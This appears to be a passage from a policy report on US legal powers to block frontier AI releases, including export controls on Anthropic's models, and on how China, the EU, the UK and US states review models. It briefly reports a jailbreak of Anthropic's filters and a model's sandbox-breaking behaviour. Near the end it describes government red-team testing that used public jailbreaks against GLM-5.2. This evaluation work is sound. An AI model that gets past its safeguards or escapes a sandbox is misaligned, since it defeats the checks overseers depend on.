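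Hostility therefore more plausibly explains how quickly officials went from a request to a ban than why they were interested in Mythos-level models. The members of Congress asked whether the Commerce Department had tested other companies' models, including open-weight ones, against the same standard. If it had, and only Anthropic's models failed, the charge of political targeting would be much weaker.

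## Does the US government have the legal power to stop a release?

No US statute gives officials a general power to block the release of an AI model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what Americans may send or show to foreigners, to cut off foreign users of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. American users lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign ones. Lawyers still disagree about whether the department had the power to cut off even foreign users, and the one lawsuit that might have settled the question ended without a ruling.

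### How export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president restrict exports of civilian goods that also have military uses. Unlike earlier export statutes, it has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through regulations.

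The regulations cover physical goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, make or use another controlled item. A confidential manual for making advanced chips, for example, is technology. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

People can pass on information without sending anything across a border, so the regulations treat some conversations as exports. Under the bureau's regulation *Export*, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the US counts as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The bureau's regulation *Release* defines a release as an inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreigner, or a spoken or written exchange of either. If an engineer in Boston shows the chip manual to a French colleague, the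 company has exported it to France. According to the bureau's page *Deemed Exports*, the rule exempts permanent residents and certain protected people.

BIS normally publishes its licence requirements, but it can also impose them by is-informed letter. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly, mainly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national, and Lutnick cited two legal grounds for it.

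### Emerging technology

Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code requires the commerce secretary to control exports of "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The statute, as published on FindLaw, allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". That wording plainly permits a letter to one company before any rule is published.

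However, the power covers only technology that the government has identified through a process set out in the same section. In that process, the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments have to consider how far other countries have developed the technology and whether controls would slow its spread, and they have to let the public comment.

The four members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick in June also asked whether his department had followed that process, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the is-informed letter had gone through no interagency review and needed none, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said that State, Defense and Energy review licence applications but don't have to approve is-informed letters. His explanation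 doesn't address how Anthropic's models came to be an identified technology.

Commerce could reply that an earlier finding about AI in general covers Claude. It could also argue that interim controls exist for emergencies. A model's abilities may become clear within days, while public comment takes months, so a power that had to wait for comment would be useless in an emergency. But the statute presents interim controls as an alternative to publishing further regulations, which happens after a technology has been identified, so they don't obviously replace the identification.

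The section also requires the secretary, when choosing how strict a control should be, to consider which countries already face export restrictions and who is likely to use the technology. A requirement that treated a Canadian programmer the same as a North Korean one gives little indication that the secretary considered these factors.

### Military intelligence

The other ground, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, fits better because it doesn't depend on any earlier process. *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lets the Bureau of Industry and Security notify a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. The rule covers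 officers of those services wherever they are, so it would apply to a Chinese military intelligence unit working from Paris.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that Commerce restricted all foreign nationals under a rule about named countries, and notes that the letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk a factual basis. But it knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign national, whatever their country or purpose.

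The government would answer that a ban limited to China and Russia would be easy to evade if Anthropic can't verify who its users are. Using Fable requires only an account, and an intelligence officer can open one through a front company in a friendly country. Kessler told the committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call".

That reasoning would justify a worldwide ban on almost any powerful product sold online, which is hard to reconcile with a rule about specific exports. BIS also reviews licence applications under the rule with a presumption of denial, so in practice the licence requirement was close to a ban. Anthropic could have applied for a licence to serve its Canadian customers, but it would probably have been refused.

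### Is an answer from a hosted model an export?

Both grounds apply only if Anthropic was exporting something. When someone abroad uses Fable, they receive text, and the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein writes that weights are the easiest part of a model to control (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), but a control on weights would apply mainly to Anthropic's foreign employees and not to ordinary users.

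The Commerce Department has considered similar cases three times, in advisory opinions on cloud computing that are still on its website. In the earliest, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that renting out computing power falls outside the regulations, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Providers therefore don't have to ask customers' nationality, which Anthropic would have needed to know to keep serving Americans.

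A 2011 opinion found that a foreign employee who maintains cloud servers does not receive an export of the customers' data by doing so, though giving that employee other controlled technology may be an export (summarised in Export Compliance Training Institute, *What Happens in the Cloud, Stays in the Cloud*). In 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security found "no export of software" when foreigners run a program on an American server without downloading it (*Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts*, 2014).

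The government can point to a caveat in the 2014 opinion that "there may be export of technology in this context". The 2009 opinion also assumed a provider that couldn't see what its customers were running, whereas an AI developer's own model writes the answers. If Mythos gives a foreign user a working exploit on request, Anthropic has done something closer to emailing expert advice abroad than to renting out a computer, and export law has long covered technical advice.

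Rozenshtein puts this argument in legal terms. If technology includes information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and those items include tools for cyberattacks, then some of a model's answers are arguably technology, and the user clearly receives them. The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless finds the government's case "persuasive". In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026), Loveless argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that when dangerous abilities may leak, the cautious course is to stop the exports first and settle the technical dispute afterwards.

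The argument works best for dangerous answers, which are a small part of what Fable produces. The letter covered the models as a whole, and as Harvard Law Review points out, Commerce did not name the controlled items that the models' answers would help anyone build. To justify banning the harmless answers too, the department has to argue that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably block the dangerous ones, a point Rozenshtein also makes. The legal question then depends on the disputed facts about Amazon's jailbreak, where the published evidence favoured Anthropic.

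Commerce could also argue that access eventually gives away the model itself, because a foreign laboratory can distil it. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. Skilled engineers can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, but the regulations say that giving object code to a foreigner inside the US is not a deemed export. BIS also explained in 2016 that "potential access" to technology is not a release. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise shouldn't make a chat with a model a release.

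The comparison works only inside the US, because the exemption for object code applies to deemed exports there. A company that sends object code abroad is still exporting software, so for foreigners in other countries, critics have to rely on the simpler point that Anthropic sends them no software at all. Distillation takes a very large number of queries, which gives Commerce a reason to control bulk access by suspicious accounts, but it is a poor reason to cut off a lawyer in Toronto who asks ten questions a day.

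Congress seems to doubt that BIS can already regulate remote access to controlled items. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill to let BIS regulate remote access as well as exports. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) says that BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports. The bill, Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, would cover a foreigner's use of a controlled item over a network if the commerce secretary decides that the use could seriously threaten national security. Its Senate sponsors say that the 2018 act does not explicitly address remote access, according to the Office of Senator McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

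Critics infer that Commerce lacks this power today, since otherwise Congress would have no need to grant it. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators also pass bills to confirm powers that agencies already claim. The department's conduct adds some support. In November 2026 it issued a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips in foreign data centres. According to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), the rule requires licences for exporting the chips to such data centres. Commerce based the rule largely on hardware that crosses a border, five months after it had treated access to Claude as an export.

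The remote access bill was still pending in the Senate in late November, as Kasanmascheff (2026) reported in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* lists three export bills approved in early December for inclusion in the annual defence package, but the remote access bill is not among them.

The regulations exempt software that is already widely available, and Harvard Law Review calls this a "plausible out" for Anthropic, which had sold Fable to the public for three days. But the main defence is that users never received the model's software, which makes it hard to argue that Anthropic published it to them. Its lawyers could present the two arguments as alternatives, but a judge would probably accept only one. The exemption fits open-weight models much better because anyone can download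 them, so export control may be weakest for the releases that nobody can reverse.

### What the executive order left untouched

The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the action against Anthropic was what Executive Order 14409 had ruled out ten days earlier. The complaint is fair politically but fails legally, because the disclaimer in section 3(c) restrains only that section and leaves the agencies' other powers intact. When a congressman asked in July how the government could get the next laboratory to come forward voluntarily, Kessler pointed to those powers, replying that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

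The other tools have problems too.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. It is in some respects broader than export control, and the Treasury already uses it to bar certain cloud services to Russia. But Congress excluded "informational materials" such as books and films from the act, and a model's answers may qualify. A Harvard Law Review essay argues that this route is legally even weaker than the one Commerce chose. Section 4817 adopts the same exclusion for emerging technology, so the objection also applies to half of the legal basis for the June letter, although the essay describes the exclusion as a limit that the export regulations lack.

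Commerce can also control what Americans do, whether or not an item is involved. According to the 2009 opinion, a cloud provider still needs a licence if it knows that its service will directly help certain foreign missile, chemical or biological weapons programmes. A rule summarised in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* extended such controls to support for military intelligence, and the bureau proposed a further expansion in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024). This power suits hosted models because it covers services and avoids the argument about release. But it is narrow. Commerce could use it to punish Anthropic for knowingly serving a Russian intelligence unit, but it offers little basis for cutting off the general public.

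The Defense Production Act, which Biden used to impose his reporting requirement, lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones and collect information from industry. Officials could use it to demand test results, and perhaps early access. The act is much less useful for stopping a company from selling something, because it is mainly about getting goods produced.

Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly use of export controls. BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control in its temporary category for newly controlled items, so that every developer could read the same rule. The uncertainty about remote access would remain, however. More importantly, none of these powers gives officials a direct way to stop Americans from using an American model. The June letter had that effect because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality. A developer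 that verified citizenship could comply with an identical letter and keep its domestic customers.

### Free speech and informal pressure

Anthropic has already won one case by arguing that the government punished it for its opinions. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally when it labelled the company a supply chain risk. She found that officials wanted to make "a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising them (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). In September a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the government in a narrower case about the same dispute, ruling that the Pentagon could cite national security to keep Claude out of its supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

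Neither ruling concerned export control, but together they suggest that a court might intervene against a release order if the record showed that officials were punishing criticism, and might give officials much more room if it showed a security concern. A court hearing a challenge to the June letter would have had evidence of both. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. As for the security concern, Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had reported the jailbreak.

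A broader argument is that the controls restrict speech regardless of the officials' motives. Users have an interest in receiving information, and a licence requirement blocks that information before it reaches them, a kind of restriction American courts view with particular suspicion. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as protected speech or, if they do, whose speech they are. Officials would also say they were regulating what a tool can do, such as break into a network, not the ideas it expresses.

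The law on informal pressure matters more for the request to OpenAI, because nobody issued an order. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had written to book distributors about titles it found objectionable, reminding them that it could recommend prosecution. The distributors stopped selling the books even though the commission had no power to ban them, and the Supreme Court held the practice unconstitutional. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the court unanimously allowed a suit by a gun-rights group that accused a New York regulator of pressuring insurers to stop doing business with it. Officials may try to persuade, but they may not use the threat of government power to suppress views they dislike. Judges consider the official's tone and powers, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

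Some of these signs were present in June. Lutnick, who discussed GPT-5.6 with Altman, had used his export powers on a competitor 12 days earlier. But both Supreme Court cases were about suppressing views, whereas officials asked OpenAI to delay a product because of what it could do to computer systems. Unless a court treats releasing a model as speech, the doctrine protects developers who are punished for criticising the government far better than those asked to wait for a security test. It also helps only developers who are willing to sue. OpenAI said publicly that it was limiting the preview at the government's request, but it cooperated because it saw that as the best route to a wider release.

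### The lawsuit that ended early

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June and asked the federal court in Washington to strike down the directive. Its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable, and it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Legion argued that no existing export classification covers access to models hosted in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It also claimed that the models fell within the protection for informational materials. Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

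Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, and Legion then dropped its claims, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July. No judge ruled on whether access to a hosted model is an export. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. If Commerce reimposed the controls, a customer could bring much the same case, but the department could lift them again before a court ruled.

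A case that did reach a decision would be hard to win. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the ordinary procedure for challenging agencies, so a company usually has to show that Commerce broke a clear limit in the statute. FedEx tried this and lost after Commerce made carriers responsible for the contents of their customers' parcels (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce*, 2020). *Out of Control*, a law review article on a different export rule, calls challenges in American courts "relative long shots" because judges defer to the government on national security.

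Under that standard, the government probably wins the dispute over what "release" means if the word is truly ambiguous. The critics' procedural objection to the emerging-technology ground is better suited to court, because under the statute the identification process "shall" include public comment. Even if a court accepted that objection, Commerce could still defend the letter on the military-intelligence ground. A constitutional claim would avoid the narrow standard.

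### Why developers comply anyway

Anthropic complied on 12 June partly because it had a signed order with legal penalties attached. News Times quotes the letter as applying "until further notice". Under the 2018 act, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. Even if Anthropic's lawyers had thought it 80% likely that a court would find the letter invalid, executives who kept Fable running would have accepted a one-in-five chance that every foreign login was a crime, to avoid a shutdown that turned out to last 18 days.

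A doubtful legal power of this kind deters companies nearly as well as a clear one. It may even suit officials better, because companies would also know the limits of a power set out in a clear statute. Commerce has never had to defend its interpretation of the law in court, and because it withdrew the letter, it can still rely on that interpretation in the next case.

Law played a smaller part in OpenAI's delay in June. The company had received no letter, faced no licence requirement and had no legal duty to wait. But officials who had just shown what they could do to a competitor had asked it to, and it had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with them. Most developers now face that situation. Even if a company's lawyers are confident that Commerce is wrong, it still has to decide whether being proved right months later is worth a disrupted launch.

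## Do other governments require approval before release?

China requires approval before a company opens a chatbot or similar AI service to the public. The European Union, the United Kingdom, California and New York do not, although a developer may have to notify officials or publish safety documents, and the leading companies in Britain usually let a government institute test their models.

### China: clearance for public services

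The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023. According to *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026), any service with "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment and file with the regulator. Officials read these vague phrases broadly enough to cover nearly any chatbot that the Chinese public can use.

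A developer goes through roughly these steps:

1. It tests its own model, or hires a specialist firm to do so, against a technical standard.
2. It applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, with the results and details of its training data.
3. Officials check the papers, put their own questions to the model, and may send the developer away to make changes.
4. The national regulator adds the service to a public register, and the developer can open it to the public.

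Under rules from 2022, the provider has ten working days after launch to submit a separate filing describing the algorithm, and the regulator has 30 working days to respond. That filing alone is therefore only a notification, but a launch has to wait for the filing for generative services.

The technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), lists 31 risks, including inciting subversion, ethnic discrimination and leaking trade secrets. The developer must have a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering these risks and test the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it ought to answer. The 5% limit stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything. Staff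 must also check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

The regulator reported that 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. Waiting times are harder to establish. *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (Financial Times, 2024) cites an employee of a company whose model failed the first time for reasons that officials did not make clear. It passed on the second attempt, but the whole process took months. By comparison, the early-access window in Executive Order 14409 is at most 30 days.

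The measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop a model or use it internally without offering it to that public. Publishing weights for download does not appear to count as such a service, so a developer can release an open-weight model worldwide and file only for the chatbot it runs in China. A Chinese company that builds a public service on someone else's model is expected to choose one already on the register. The requirement therefore falls on whoever runs a service in China, and it does not protect users in other countries who download the weights.

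The system also largely leaves out frontier cyber ability, because none of its pass marks measures how well a model can break into a network. Some of the published evidence on Chinese models' cyber ability comes from foreign governments. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tests as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. AISI and CAISI jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. Chinese officials may privately ask a company to hold back a dangerous model, but the filing rules don't require them to look for one.

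According to Carvao, Washington and Beijing both want to see powerful models before release because enforcement afterwards may come too late. China's system is part of a wider apparatus of censorship and state supervision, whereas American officials talk about cybersecurity and national security. China's filing requirement shows most of the signs of a default: launches wait for the result, launching without a filing breaks the rules, and companies know they are covered. But the review mainly covers what a chatbot tells Chinese users, so it is a poor guide to how a government would review a model's hacking ability.

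### European Union: early notice and powers after launch

A developer whose model passes 10^25 operations takes on several legal duties in the EU before launch, yet still chooses its own release date.

Under the AI Act, the developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers can calculate training compute in advance, so this notice comes early. The example 90-day training run in the section on thresholds would cross 10^25 on about the third day, so the developer would have to notify the Commission at least ten weeks before training ended. The developer can argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can reject the argument.

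The developer then has to run tests, including adversarial ones, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. CSIS finds that these duties cover more models and more kinds of harm than any US state law does. American state bills focus on weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes committed by AI with little human control and, in most cases, loss of control. The EU rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

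The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, lets companies show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. A signatory writes a safety framework and, for each new model, a report explaining why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. It must send the report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, by the time the model goes on the market, but it can send an interim version and complete it within 15 working days. The act does not require outside evaluation, but the code asks signatories to bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

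None of this amounts to clearance, because a developer can start selling a model the same day it submits its report, without waiting for the AI Office to reply.

The EU's strongest powers apply once a model is on the market. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate the model through remote access or its source code. The Commission can ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a company that fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer in Europe could thus face a reversal like Anthropic's in June, when officials forced a model off the market three days after release. The EU's powers have a published legal basis, though, and the company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

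These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The act lets the Commission fine model developers from 2 August 2026, and gives models on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to simplify the act, mainly by postponing separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The amendments did not change the 10^25 threshold.

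The EU can set conditions for selling a model in Europe, but it has little power over a company that keeps its most dangerous model off the European market. The act's duties begin when a developer puts a model on that market, and Anthropic offered Mythos only to partners it had chosen. Whether such a limited preview counts as the European market is arguable, and a model offered only to American organisations is almost certainly outside it. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported in May that European governments were seeking access to models like Mythos for their own security testing. A month later, the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic made access harder because its licence requirement also covered European officials.

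### United Kingdom: testing without a statute

The UK gets earlier access to models than the EU does, though it has no legal power to demand it. AISI, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, says it tests leading AI systems before public release and helps companies make them safer. On 16 June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of the few organisations to receive Mythos and Fable before launch, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

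The institute can offer companies unusual expertise. According to *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint, it has an annual budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The column puts the equivalent American agency's budget at $10 million a year. The actual gap between the two countries is smaller, because the NSA also tests models and the American figure excludes its spending.

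Companies also give the institute unusually open access. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra without the guardrails against cyberattacks in the public versions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The developer decides what to do with the findings. Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's policy chief for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told a parliamentary committee that the company would treat a warning from the institute or the British security services as a top priority, and could pause a model's training or deployment or withhold its release. Lord Booth Smith, for Anthropic, said the company would withdraw a model if one of these bodies presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, a Polish report on the hearing, says both men limited these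 promises to models their companies control, since other firms may run the models on their own servers. The promises carry political weight, but each company would still judge for itself whether the evidence was convincing.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any leading developer skips British testing, because the government is selective about which models it discloses. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Five months later the government did name Mythos and Fable, to show how good its access was.

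### Which government tests first?

The UK's lack of legal power became a problem in September 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, and the British institute was not among them. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. It also cited a Financial Times report that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

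Politico supplied an explanation on 24 September. In *White House tells AI giants to hold models back from UK safety*, an account in the London newspaper City AM the next morning, Koopman (2026) reported that the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models before the British institute got them. The office was one of two in the White House that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June. A senior administration official said Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with allies, and that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model". Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to US organisations and that the company was working with the government to widen access.

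A British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the US had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from the UK institute, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request therefore has better support than most accounts of American review. There is less support for the claim that this had always been policy. The institute had tested Mythos, Fable and GPT-6 Astra before release. American agencies could have tested them first each time, but Bloomberg described the request as a change of policy, and the institute had never before missed an Anthropic model. Either the rule was newer than the official suggested or officials had not enforced it.

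Under the request, British testers could in theory still test a model after the Americans had finished, but it might launch before they got the chance. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1, which selected customers were already using. In a letter quoted by Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, he said it still had early access to some of the most capable models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit two models within a month, but the other reports name only Mythos 5.1.

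American officials have a reasonable security argument. A model with Mythos's hacking skills could help a foreign intelligence service, even a friendly one, before American agencies have protected their own networks. But a second team of testers can catch what the first team misses. The British tests of the original Mythos, for example, usefully corrected Anthropic's public claims by showing that the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on well-defended networks. A fixed order also makes testing take longer, unless the agencies work at the same time.

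Officials needed no new legal power to get Anthropic to comply. Giving a model to British testers means giving it to foreign nationals, and Commerce had required a licence for that in June, so Anthropic had good reason to expect trouble if it ignored the request. This clearance was narrower than the one in June. Washington decided when an allied government could see a model, while the launch to American customers went ahead.

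The restriction lasted a few weeks. On 11 October, CNA's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* carried a Reuters story on a Telegraph report that the administration had dropped it. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credited Narayan's lobbying for the reversal. The next day Narayan confirmed in a speech that the institute would be able to test the most powerful models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that when Bloomberg asked him how long this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

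The first public test of the reversal came with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November. The British institute and two outside evaluators, METR and Frontier Design, had tested the underlying model before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. So Britain had regained access to Anthropic's strongest model within about a month of the reversal. The report gives no testing dates, so it is unclear whether American agencies still went first.

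### California, New York and other US states

State laws require disclosure, but none in California or New York makes a developer show the state an unreleased model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires every covered developer to publish a report on a new frontier model before or at launch. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including how far outside evaluators took part. They can launch the model the same day they publish these documents. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

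New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. According to CSIS, both states dropped plans to require outside evaluation. New York legislators removed the requirement from the first version of their bill after fierce opposition. California added one to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. On outside evaluation, the final laws require developers only to disclose whether they used it.

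Illinois went further. CSIS reports that SB 315, approved by June 2026, requires outside evaluation by independent experts rather than state officials. A similar bill in Michigan was far from passing. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, included a stricter requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer state bills contains that requirement.

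These state laws could still influence federal policy, because they show which duties companies will accept. But the Trump administration opposes them. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Notification | Access for testing | Advisory review | Clearance |
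|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, public services | Compulsory | Officials question the model | Changes requested during filing | Yes, mainly for content |
| EU, above 10^25 operations | Compulsory, within two weeks | AI Office can demand it | No fixed review before launch | No, but powers to restrict or recall |
| UK | Voluntary | Voluntary, usual for leading models | Yes | No |
| California and New York | Public reports and incident reports | No | No | No |
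| US federal government | Voluntary | Voluntary, up to 30 days for covered models | Yes | Not by law, but officials have delayed access |

The EU has the strongest legal right to be told about a large model before its release, but it doesn't routinely test models before they launch. The UK does, but it can't require developers to take part. Only China requires approval before release, and a model that is very good at hacking can still pass its tests.

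The US government is therefore the one most able to delay a launch by the leading American companies. It also influences what other governments can do, as the British institute found in September. An EU duty can make a company postpone its European release while it continues to sell at home, but a US objection may cause customers everywhere to lose access.

### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

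Two international initiatives in November 2026 addressed outside testing, and neither proposed clearance. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", without deadlines or common limits on risk. That wording lets each signatory decide when testing is appropriate. The United States and China, the governments most able to stop a release, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

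The British proposal is more ambitious about membership. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the United Nations in September that Britain wanted to be an "honest broker" and help draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, LBC reported. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies that includes the US and China, to seek a Manchester Compact. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

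"Independent checks" could mean tests by a government institute or an audit by a private firm, and the difference matters to Britain. If the compact gave allied institutes a right to see models before release, it would settle the kind of dispute that kept Mythos 5.1 from British testers. But the US government would have to accept that limit on its control, and Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard.

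## What can a review before release find, and what does it miss?

Government tests before release are good at showing that a model can do something dangerous, but much worse at showing that it can't. They also come late, because developers use new models internally before launching them.

### What testers do

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers most of the usual methods. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) released in June.

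Much of the work is automatic, with a program scoring the model on a benchmark. ExploitBench, for example, uses 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. A model earns points for each stage of an attack it completes, from crashing the software to running code of its choice. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the points, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%.

CAISI combines several benchmarks on one scale, using a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task, so if the lower-scoring model solves it half the time, the higher-scoring one solves it about 91% of the time.

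A model may refuse a task or give up on it, so testers also try to draw out its full ability, which they call elicitation. CAISI switched off the American models' outer filters for these tests and ran GLM-5.2 with the settings its developer recommends. Biology tests also need human participants. Anthropic had specialists work with Mythos 5.2 on a problem about viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of the 16 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without it. But no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, according to passages from Anthropic's safety report that thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

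To test safeguards, testers leave the filters on and try to get past them. CAISI sent 30 openly malicious hacking requests to GLM-5.2, with and without publicly available jailbreaks, and the model refused most of them. But it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that had no malicious wording. Users can also remove the refusals from an open-weight model, so these results understate how easily people could misuse it.

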